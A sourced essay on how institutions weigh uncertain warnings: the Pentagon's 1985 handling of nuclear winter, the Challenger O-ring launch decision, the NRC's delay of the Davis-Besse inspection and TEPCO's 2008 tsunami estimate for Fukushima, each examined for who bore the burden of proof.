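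The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment since declassified, summarises the TTAPS base case, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war. In that scenario, the war would put 225 million tons of smoke and about 960 million tons of fine dust into the air. The smoke would cut sunlight at the ground in the northern mid-latitudes by more than 95% for over a week. Temperatures would stay below freezing for about three months and would not begin to return to normal for about a year.

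Another TTAPS scenario used only 100 megatons, with 1,000 warheads hitting about 100 cities. It had a fiftieth of the explosive force of the 5,000-megaton scenario but produced more than half as much smoke, because cities contain so much flammable material. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports a calculated cooling of 20 to 40°C for an attack of that size.

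The TTAPS model had one dimension, height, and represented the hemisphere as a single column of air over a planet that was either all land or all ocean, with the smoke spread evenly from the start. Real oceans store a great deal of heat and would warm the land near them, so the model exaggerated the cooling, as TTAPS acknowledged. Other simplifications could have caused errors in either direction. For example, TTAPS assumed that smoke would leave the atmosphere at the normal rate, but a war might change the weather enough to speed up or slow its removal.

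The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the research at the Pentagon's request and expense, and reported in December 1984. Its committee would not vouch for any particular temperature. (GAO reports the committee's summer cooling as 50 to 77°F, apparently because it converted 10 and 25°C as thermometer readings. A drop of 10 to 25°C is 18 to 45°F.) The committee did find "a clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, unless at least one effect lay near the mild end of its range or the committee had overlooked a mitigating effect.

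Middling assumptions therefore led to a severe result. But the committee listed five uncertain physical processes, and if any one of them lay near the mild end, that would be enough to prevent a severe effect. If each had an independent one in ten chance of lying there, the chance that at least one did would be about 41%. The one in ten is invented, but with odds like these the committee could have had grave doubts about the prediction and still thought a severe effect more likely than not.

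### The Pentagon's answer

Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, to evaluate what the research implied for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence. He replied in March 1985 with the Department of Defense's report *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*. The Department reported fairly general agreement that a major nuclear attack could set off roughly the sequence that TTAPS described. But it said that nobody could predict, "even in gross terms", how much the temperature would fall, for how long, or whether the climatic effects would rival the direct destruction. An advisory task force had told the Department that the evidence was consistent both with months of freezing and with no long-term effect.

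The Department's most striking evidence came from a study it had funded. Small and Bush examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, accounting for the vegetation and monthly weather at each. They found less wildfire smoke than TTAPS had assumed, by a factor of over 30 in July and almost 300 in January. The Department cited the gap to show how uncertain one of several critical quantities was, and said work was under way to resolve it.

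That was a fair use of the result, which applied to wildfires but not to city fires. The CIA called smoke from burning cities the key variable, though it also thought early American calculations had grossly exaggerated the amount. The 100-megaton scenario did not depend on smoke from forests. Even if wildfires produced no smoke, the hypothesis would survive unless the estimates for cities were also badly wrong.

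The Department proposed more research. Its own spending on the subject was due to rise from $400,000 in fiscal year 1983 to $2.5 million in 1986. According to GAO, money from two other agencies brought the government's total for 1986 to $5.5 million. The scientists and officials who drafted the research plan had offered options of up to $14 million for that year. Neither of their two larger options included new money for studying targets or policy.

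The Department of Defense concluded that its three main policies remained "fundamentally sound": deterrence, negotiated arms reductions and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme on shooting down missiles. It said it would be prudent to develop further measures as understanding improved, but that it had "inadequate knowledge" to judge them at the time.

Sagan attacked this conclusion at a House hearing in mid-March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, he said he would give the paper a D if a graduate student had submitted it, or a C minus if he was in a good mood. He objected that it left out the effects on food and society, and that the Pentagon had used the exercise to justify the administration's arms policies instead of reappraising them. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense,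 answered that he hadn't heard "a word of science" from Sagan and that an effective deterrent was the best assurance that nuclear winter would never happen.

Congress was also dissatisfied and ordered a second report, due by March 1986. Meanwhile, GAO interviewed scientists, officials and policy analysts, and found no consensus on whether policy should change. Some wanted massive cuts in nuclear arsenals. Others feared that cuts would make war seem safer or encourage other countries to catch up. A Joint Chiefs of Staff official told GAO that target planners counted only the damage from the immediate blast, and that no new guidance was planned.

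### Whether the Pentagon applied two standards

Sagan's charge of justification can be tested against what the Department of Defense wrote about particular measures.

| Measure | Part of existing policy? | How the Department treated the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Modernise nuclear forces, with greater accuracy and lower yields | Yes | The possibility of climatic effects "adds urgency" |
| Research missile defence | Yes | Even a simple defence may reduce the effects more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union would soon accept |
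| Explode warheads lower, to start fewer fires | No | More fallout might outweigh the benefit, so better information is needed first |
| Change civil defence plans | No | Impractical until the science develops |
| Rely on fear of nuclear winter to deter the Soviet Union | No | Rejected, because the effects are uncertain |

The Department's responses fit the charge. It counted a possible climatic effect in favour of measures that were already policy, but wanted more information when the measures were not.

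There is a reasonable case for treating the two groups differently. Cheaper measures need less evidence to justify them, and a programme that the government will pay for anyway costs nothing extra. If modernisation was justified on other grounds, any chance that it would also reduce nuclear winter was a further reason to hurry. For a new measure, the climatic benefit alone had to justify the cost, or supporters at least had to show that the measure wouldn't do more harm through fallout.

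But this argument addresses only a measure's drawbacks. A measure must also work, and the Department did not judge effectiveness consistently. It said that it could not predict the climatic effect of any given attack, and it found the evidence on burst heights inadequate for a judgement about relative effectiveness. Yet it made such a judgement when it said that missile defence "may" do more than arms reductions to limit the effect on the atmosphere. The word "may" makes the claim more modest, but nobody was claiming that lower bursts were certain to work either.

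In the summer of 1985 a consultant, the Palomar Corporation, gave the Pentagon a study that casts doubt on the favourable half of the table. The Los Angeles Times obtained the study under the Freedom of Information Act and described it in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Palomar warned that smoke and dust could blind the sensors of a missile defence. It also suggested that small missiles with single warheads might be more useful than the ten-warhead MX, one of the administration's new weapons. Taking nuclear winter seriously could therefore have meant revising the modernisation programme, whereas the Department had treated the possibility only as a reason to carry the programme out faster.

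The Pentagon's opponents were no more willing to change their views. Rueter and Kalil reviewed the debate in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991) and found that hawks and doves had both responded ideologically. Hawks took the findings as support for limited nuclear options, modernisation and missile defence, while doves took them as support for arms control or disarmament. Sagan, for instance, wanted arsenals small enough to make nuclear winter impossible, and a popular version of this argument relied on the 100-megaton scenario. Most of the scientists GAO consulted, whatever they thought of the hypothesis, doubted that such a simple threshold existed, because the effects depended so much on what burned.

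### What a change might have cost

The Pentagon had a better argument than scientific uncertainty, which was that a change of strategy could make war more likely. The argument can be put in the form of an action threshold, with lives in place of money. Suppose a major war would kill D people directly, and that with probability p its smoke would kill W more. A new strategy would prevent a share e of the climatic deaths, but would raise the chance of war by a fraction r because American threats would be less frightening. The new strategy saves lives on average if

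(1 + r)(D + (1 − e)pW) < D + pW.

As long as e is greater than r(1 − e), this is equivalent to

p > rD / (W[e − r(1 − e)]).

The chance of war under the old strategy cancels out, so people could disagree about it and still agree on the threshold. The table uses invented figures of 500 million direct deaths and 2 billion climatic deaths, with a strategy that would prevent half of the climatic deaths.

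| Increase in the chance of war | Probability of severe climatic effects needed to justify the change |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
| More than about 67% | No probability is high enough |

If the change would weaken deterrence only slightly, a 5.6% probability of nuclear winter would be enough to justify it, and the National Academy's 1985 finding of a "clear possibility" is hard to read as less than that. If the change would make war 50% more likely, even a 50% probability of nuclear winter would barely justify it. Much of the apparent disagreement about atmospheric science was therefore about r, the increase in the likelihood of war.

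Nobody knew r, and there was no research programme to find it. The Department of Defense conceded that it would probably never know for certain what Soviet leaders understood about climatic effects or how this would influence them in a crisis. Its judgement that deterrence must not be weakened rested on less evidence than the climate models did, but no one at the Pentagon suggested suspending that judgement until better evidence arrived. The existing strategy stayed in place by default. This had some justification, since four decades had passed without a nuclear war, but a single period of peace can't show how much the details of targeting contributed to it.

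In the preface to its report, the Department recalled earlier scares about the global effects of nuclear weapons. It wrote that each had led to the conclusion that the basic elements of policy would remain sound even if the effect were very widespread and very severe, and that the need for a strong deterrent "remains true today". If that was its view, the uncertainty about soot was irrelevant to the central question of whether to rely on nuclear deterrence, and could matter only for details such as yields, burst heights and food stocks.

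Officials at the White House science office told GAO that the basic science had to come first and that policy assessments were years away. When they saw GAO's draft, they objected that discussing possible implications gave the theory more validity than was warranted. GAO disagreed, arguing that without such a discussion nobody could tell which findings would matter to a decision.

### The retreat from the worst estimates

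Later three-dimensional models, which could include winds, coastlines and ocean heat, tended to show less cooling than TTAPS had. The climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the mid-1980s that the most apocalyptic outcomes had become very improbable. In January 1990 the TTAPS group published its own reappraisal in *Science*, and that month the *New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back".

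A few months before that headline, the climatologist Alan Robock had published an article called "New Models Confirm Nuclear Winter". Both titles were defensible, because the newer models still supported the basic mechanism and a large cooling, but not the near-total darkness and deep freeze of the first estimates.

The Pentagon was right to distrust a one-dimensional model, but that does not settle whether it was right to leave its strategy unchanged. That decision has to be judged on what people knew in 1985, when the Pentagon itself said it could not exclude months of freezing. Smaller temperature changes can also do great harm, so the expected deaths may not have fallen in proportion to the projected cooling. Scouras and colleagues cite more recent studies of a regional war with 100 low-yield weapons, which projected cooling of one to two degrees Celsius. This is a small fraction of the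 TTAPS figure, but it could badly damage the world's food supply. Scouras and colleagues think even a moderate nuclear winter could kill as many people as the direct effects of the war, or more.

According to Scouras and colleagues, many military and political leaders, if they think about nuclear winter at all, dismiss it as a Cold War hypothesis that scientists debunked in the late 1980s.

### The cost of appearing worried

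Scouras and colleagues, who work at a Johns Hopkins laboratory that does national security research, offer a different explanation of why the United States has ignored nuclear winter. They agree that uncertainty has contributed to complacency, but they doubt that it is the most important reason and give two others.

A single country can do little to prevent a nuclear winter. Any major nuclear power might be able to cause one by itself, so no country can rule one out by changing only its own forces. The most effective remedies are very large cuts in arsenals and a rule against targeting cities. Both would need rivals to cooperate, and checking their compliance would be difficult or impossible.

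The other reason, which they call "largely unspoken", concerns bargaining. Deterrence works only if an adversary believes that a country would carry out its threat. A government known to fear nuclear winter would seem less likely to retaliate, because retaliation might starve its own people. An adversary without that fear could take greater risks in a crisis and expect the other side to give way. Each side therefore gains if only the other worries about nuclear winter. Competing AI developers may face much the same incentive.

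Two documents from the time support this account. The Palomar study warned that threats of limited nuclear strikes, which the United States relied on to protect its European allies, might lose credibility if such strikes could cause a nuclear winter that endangered the United States itself. The CIA had concluded that Moscow was promoting the hypothesis abroad to turn Western opinion against new American weapons, while Soviet scientists privately admitted substantial uncertainties. An American official could easily have seen any public concession as helping Moscow.

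The nuclear winter hypothesis contradicted Soviet military doctrine, which called for massive early strikes. The CIA therefore predicted that if Soviet officials had to take it seriously, they would probably demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof", which the research probably could not meet. The CIA expected no change in Soviet policy, partly because the science was unconvincing but more importantly because Soviet leaders saw no American response. Three months later the Pentagon published its own reasons for leaving American strategy unchanged.

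The resemblance is suggestive, but a forecast about Moscow isn't evidence of motives in Washington. The forecast does show American analysts understood that an institution might raise its standard of proof because a claim was inconvenient, and that each superpower might wait for the other to move first.

The bargaining account fits the refusal to weaken retaliatory threats, but it doesn't explain why the government neglected civil defence. Stockpiling food requires no cooperation from a rival and would hardly make retaliation less credible. Stockpiling might reveal what leaders believed, and the CIA suggested watching for larger Soviet food stocks as an early sign of concern, but the ordinary explanation still seems more likely. The civil defence agency didn't expect to find cost-effective measures before the science improved, and GAO recorded a common view that the country couldn't protect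 its people from even the immediate effects of an attack.

The first reason doesn't justify doing nothing, either. Scouras and colleagues argue that many conceivable wars would fall between harmless and catastrophic, and that even limited precautions by one side could then save many lives. These include using lower yields, changing burst heights and avoiding targets surrounded by combustible material. Yields have come down, and the world's arsenals have fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads to about 13,000. Scouras and colleagues attribute these changes to better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War, and find no sign that any nuclear state has altered its war plans because of nuclear winter.

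For four decades the estimates fell and rose again, and strategy seems not to have responded to either change. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, one would expect the plans to have changed at some point, or planners at least to have said which finding would change their minds. The lack of response therefore favours the explanation of Scouras and colleagues, or another in which the evidence was secondary. It can't prove that bargaining was the reason, because simple neglect would have left the same record. Scouras and colleagues want the government to reconsider, with one research programme on the science and another on how to limit the worst effects without undermining deterrence.

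### New reviews, old uncertainties

Congress asked for a new scientific review in its defence legislation for 2021. The National Academies published the review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The review committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles would allow. It proposed four scenarios for future work: 2,000 warheads, 400 warheads, 150 warheads and a single warhead. It also thought a country at war would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

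The committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect the four scenarios to outcomes. It traced the chain from explosion to famine and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step. Some of the largest gaps concern how cities burn and how much soot they give off, which also troubled the 1984 reviewers. Modern buildings contain different materials from those in the cities that burned in the Second World War, so those fires may be a poor guide, and researchers still don't know how well rubble burns. The behaviour of governments, markets and hungry people is at least as hard to predict.

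To narrow the range, the committee recommended that several research groups run their models on the same assumptions and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. This is sensible science, but the review leaves open how likely each scenario is to cause severe cooling, so it gives those who decide on targeting no probability to compare with a threshold. Forty years of waiting for better evidence have not removed the uncertainty that was the original reason to wait, and some of it will remain because no one can run a nuclear war as an experiment.

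The United Nations General Assembly voted in 2024 to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. Britain voted against it, saying a new panel was unnecessary because the devastating consequences of nuclear war were already well known. In 1985 the Pentagon had kept its strategy on the grounds that the consequences were too poorly known. A government could consistently hold both views if it thought that the direct effects were certain and sufficient to deter anyone, and that the climatic effects would not change the decision.

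Scouras and colleagues had already answered that argument. They consider it illogical to treat a war that kills hundreds of millions as equivalent to one that kills billions. Many of the additional deaths would be in countries that were not at war. These countries have no say in nuclear targeting, although they can vote in the General Assembly.

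## Challenger, Davis-Besse and Fukushima

The Pentagon had no deadline for answering the nuclear winter warning, but people who run rockets and power stations often have to decide within days or hours, on incomplete evidence. Investigators and courts have left unusually full records of three such decisions, because each case ended badly or nearly did. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run past the date by which it had wanted an inspection. From 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had an estimate that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Knowing the ending makes a warning look stronger than it did at the time, so a fair judgement has to start from what people knew when they decided.

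### The night before the Challenger launch

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. At ignition the pressure made the joint flex, and the primary ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, likened sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

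NASA had known since 1982 that the booster joint had no dependable backup and that its failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after damage to seals on an earlier flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, put a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row. The officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

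On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned launch time the next morning. Thiokol had calculated that the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F on any flight. On the 53°F flight, a year earlier, hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints and left soot that Boisjoly described as "black just like coal". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the rest of the evening from testimony.

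Thiokol first raised its concern in a telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. and suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, took this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and chose not to tell the next level of management.

The conference resumed at 8:45 with about 30 people on the line in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly said he feared that a slow primary ring would let gas through when the secondary ring might no longer seal. Someone asked him to quantify the concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, and the company's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, said he could not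 recommend a launch either.

Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when the managers didn't seem to be listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision.

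At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was still a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning, when the temperature was about 31°F. A booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

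### What "inconclusive" meant

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, explained the managers' reasoning to a closed session of the Rogers Commission on 10 February. The coldest flight had the worst leakage past a primary O-ring, but the second worst had come at about the highest launch temperature. Because soot had appeared at both 53°F and 75°F, the managers thought temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot and that the soot was blacker.

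The managers also had some reassuring test results. Rings had sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of them, and in two tests a ring had sealed at 30°F, though Mulloy conceded that neither test used an actual joint. Thiokol's managers expected the secondary ring to hold if the primary ring failed, although NASA had advised against counting on that in its list of critical parts.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His team looked for a way to prove that the motor would fail and couldn't find one. He said he hadn't noticed this reversal until several days later.

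Nobody could have supplied that proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because only one of the boosters' six sealed joints leaked disastrously. The evidence could at most have shown that the chance of losing the shuttle was too high.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later estimated that chance in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, using the records of 23 earlier flights. They noted that the temperature comparison made before the launch had left out flights without seal damage, on the assumption that those flights added no information. When they included those flights, they found a link between temperature and seal damage.

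| Temperature at the joint | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| Above 65°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. The statisticians fitted a curve to the data and estimated how often damage would cause both rings to fail. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13% at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

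The 13% estimate is less certain than the pattern, because no shuttle had launched below 53°F and the estimate depends on how the curve continues below that temperature. Michael Lavine made this objection in the same journal in 1991. But Thiokol's engineers had cited this lack of data as their reason to wait. If 13% is roughly right, waiting would have reduced the risk by 11 percentage points. It would therefore have been worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay.

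Mulloy had a reasonable objection to the 53°F limit. NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He acknowledged saying something like "when do you want me to launch, next April?" and explained that the limit might have kept the shuttle on the ground until spring. McDonald could see why NASA objected to 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature at which the motor was supposed to work. Mulloy thought the 40°F limit applied only to the average temperature of the propellant. There was also an option between launching that morning and waiting until April, since Thiokol had suggested at 5:45 that NASA wait a few hours.

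### Who reversed the burden

NASA's written procedure placed the burden of proof on the contractors, who had to certify in advance that their parts were ready. Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol also meant that the default was still not to launch. Thiokol's managers could have prevented the launch by repeating their original recommendation against it. They reversed that recommendation after accepting that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, which no rule required.

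Marshall's managers denied imposing that standard of proof. Hardy testified that hard questions were normal in such reviews, and Mulloy said the break had been Thiokol's idea. Mason said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. The Rogers Commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The Commission also blamed a failure of communication. The four senior officials whom Rogers asked, including the launch director, said they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

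The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed much of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. Over several years, engineers and managers together had come to accept seal damage as normal because every flight with damage had returned safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance. In NASA's engineering culture, arguments also had to be backed by numbers, so Boisjoly's observations of soot counted for little. Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring's *Power to Explore* (1999), the Marshall Center's official history, likewise treats the Commission's account as too simple and gives more weight to technical misjudgements that engineers and managers shared.

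Hardy's account that the questioning was normal and Lund's that the burden of proof had switched can both be true. Marshall was used to attacking weak arguments. In an ordinary review, it questioned a contractor's claim to be ready, so any remaining doubt kept the shuttle on the ground. On 27 January it questioned a claim of danger in the same way, so the remaining doubt favoured a launch.

A dispute about ice the next morning followed a similar course. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch tower might break loose and damage the heat-resistant tiles. One of its vice presidents, John Peller, thought serious damage unlikely but said he could not prove it wouldn't happen. NASA's engineers calculated that the ice would miss, and the launch went ahead. The Rogers Commission found that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous and that ice played no part in the accident. It still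 called the decision to launch questionable, because NASA seemed to expect Rockwell to show that launching was dangerous instead of showing for itself that it was safe. NASA had a better case here than on the O-rings, since its calculations pointed towards safety.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on Vaughan's work, found the same pattern in 2003. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. When engineers wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, managers looked for a requirement that would justify the request. The Board suggested the outcome might have been different if any manager had asked for proof that the orbiter was unharmed.

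### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the steel lid of a reactor vessel. Some of the cracks ran around the nozzle. If such a crack spread far enough, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait, which put the burden of proof on the operators. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled at the end of March 2002.

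GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) sets out the evidence that Davis-Besse's nozzles might be leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all the plant's nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that leaks were likely. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, gives a seven in eight chance that a seventh reactor of this type would leak after the first six had. The chance was probably higher for Davis-Besse, because heat speeds up this kind of cracking and its reactor was one of the hottest in the country, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy acted appropriately over Davis-Besse event, NRC says* (2010).

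NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. According to a draft published by the NRC, standard inspections could not find this damage, and the leaks at Oconee, at under a gallon a year, were too small for ordinary instruments to detect. Only a shutdown and a proper inspection could show whether the plant was damaged. On 21 November 2001 the draft went to the NRC's five commissioners for information.

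A week later the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary. The company proposed to bring the shutdown forward to 16 February, lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598°F, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted, which let the plant run about six and a half weeks past the original date. One NRC official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". Staff did think the dedicated operator would reduce the risk considerably, but they later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

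After the shutdown, workers found cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a pineapple. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had corroded through six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the coolant, and it had begun to bulge.

### Absolute proof

In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, reported that the agency seemed to have informally adopted an "unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut down a plant. Under the official standard, the NRC could act if it lacked reasonable assurance that the public was safe. Bell also found that the NRC had delayed the Davis-Besse shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early one. GAO called this a Catch-22, since the NRC wanted proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown but needed a shutdown to get the proof.

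The commissioners rejected nearly all of this. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, gave their reply as the agency's chairman. His main points were these:

- The expert staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out running until 16 February, so the agency had not put money before safety.
- The August request had always allowed operators to justify a later date. The staff had prepared the order in case FirstEnergy failed to do so, and would have issued it then.
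- An order could rest on a lack of reasonable assurance. Only a charge that the plant had broken its no-leak rule needed an established leak, and the staff had not planned to rely on that charge.
- The inspection found nozzle cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted, and none was an immediate hazard.
- Nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion of the lid when it made the decision, so to judge the decision by the corrosion was "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

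Meserve conceded only that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was promising.

The last point is a fair defence of individuals. The agency also depended on information from FirstEnergy, which later paid a record $34 million in fines for withholding some of it. NRC (2004) added that a shutdown on 31 December would have found the same corrosion. That is probably right if the cavity took years to form, as GAO thought likely. In 2007 the NRC learned that consultants for FirstEnergy had concluded the cavity could have formed in a few weeks, which would mean the delay mattered more. FirstEnergy had commissioned that analysis for a dispute with its insurer, which is a reason to be cautious about it.

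But a regulator orders an inspection partly to find faults nobody has thought of. If it must prove a suspected fault before it can order one, it will also miss the faults it doesn't suspect. The corrosion illustrates this risk, though it isn't evidence that the staff misjudged the nozzle cracks.

### A dissent from inside the regulator

Steven Long, a senior risk analyst at the NRC, attended the meeting where the staff supposedly agreed. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, Long (2003) told the commissioners that a manager had asked for two shows of hands. The first was on whether to issue the order. The technical reviewers voted yes, and the managers, who outnumbered them, voted no. In the second, everyone agreed that Davis-Besse was unlikely to eject a nozzle before 16 February. An unlikely event can still be far too likely for a nuclear plant, and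 Long denied that raising his hand in the second vote meant he saw no significant safety concern.

Long also weakened the claim that the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions. FirstEnergy's risk assessment covered 65 of the 69 nozzles. The four it left out included the one that turned out to have a crack around it and the two next to the corroded parts of the lid.

Long's larger complaint was that the agency had applied the wrong legal test. The agency reasonably needs evidence of a leak at a plant before punishing that plant for breaking the no-leak rule. But the purpose of an inspection order is only to get information, and Long thought it circular to require that information before issuing the order. He also found it ironic that managers would not infer a leak from inspection findings at other plants, yet relied on risk calculations that used data from other plants.

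The risk calculation started with a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and break open the cooling system. FirstEnergy put the chance that such a break would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 per year, or 54 in a million. GAO's consultants judged this estimate too low, mainly because it ignored corrosion, and too uncertain to be of much value. GAO also found that even this figure exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC replied that GAO had used a figure from an intermediate step, and that the right figure was a tenth as large because the plant would run for only a few weeks.

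| Way of counting the added risk of core damage | Estimate | Guideline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate while the plant ran uninspected, as GAO counted | 54 in a million | The NRC generally refuses changes that add 10 in a million or more | About five times too high |
| Risk of the extra weeks, averaged over a year, as the NRC counted | 5 in a million | Between 1 and 10 in a million, it may approve after more analysis | Marginal |
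| Total risk of the extra weeks, under guidance for relaxing technical rules | 5 in a million | No more than 0.5 in a million | Ten times too high |

Seven weeks' share of 54 in a million is nearer 7 than 5, but both agencies used 5. The NRC was right that a brief exposure is less dangerous than a long one. Long replied that the exposure had begun before 1 January. The plant had already run for 150 days since the August request. If those days are counted with the extra weeks, the yearly rate gives a total of about 29 in a million, which fails the test that the extra weeks alone had passed. Anyone could make a long delay look acceptable by dividing it into short ones and testing each separately.

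NRC staff may have known at the time that the risk could exceed the normal guidelines. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes an NRC status report of 30 November 2001 that acknowledged this possibility but judged that the risk would not be "undue".

It is hard to say who set the standard of proof at Davis-Besse. GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant that might be unsafe or how good the evidence had to be, so the staff used guidance written for changes to operating licences. Bell reported that the responsible director had never meant to issue the shutdown order, because he thought he lacked a legal basis. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered the director raising such doubts. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for these decisions, but the NRC declined, saying that existing rules covered most cases and its most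 senior managers would decide the rest.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

An inspection could settle the question at Davis-Besse within weeks, whereas TEPCO faced a question about earthquakes that might not recur for centuries. In July 2002 a Japanese government committee on earthquake research published a long-term forecast for the Japan Trench, the deep fault zone off the country's north-east coast. The committee said that a type of earthquake that raises unusually large tsunamis could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where historical records contained none. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake over the next 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

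In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO applied this forecast to Fukushima Daiichi. They took a model of the earthquake that caused a devastating tsunami further north in 1896, moved it to the sea off the plant, and calculated that water could reach about 15.7 metres above sea level. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of less than 6 metres.

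Staff presented the result in June to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They also told him that a breakwater might take about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. At the end of July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method the industry used for tsunami estimates, to study whether the forecast was sound. The plant kept running, and TEPCO built no extra protection. On 7 March 2011 the company reported the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site and cut off the power that cooled the reactors, and three of them melted down.

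TEPCO's defenders describe the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate as a trial calculation, which assumed that an earthquake from one place could happen in another where nobody had evidence of one. The committee that issued the forecast had rated its confidence in the location and the probability as C on a scale from A to D. The government's disaster prevention council had not adopted the forecast for its planning. A manager could reasonably have concluded that seismologists disagreed.

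That disagreement does not make the risk negligible. A 6% chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year. If a sceptical manager gave the forecast a one in ten chance of being right about Fukushima, and otherwise put the risk at zero, the manager's estimate would still be about 1 in 5,000 per year. That is twice the limit the American regulator sets for reactor designers, which is one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. The comparison is rough because not every such earthquake would have flooded the site and not every flood would have melted a core. But it suggests that the forecast deserved a response even from someone who thought it was probably wrong.

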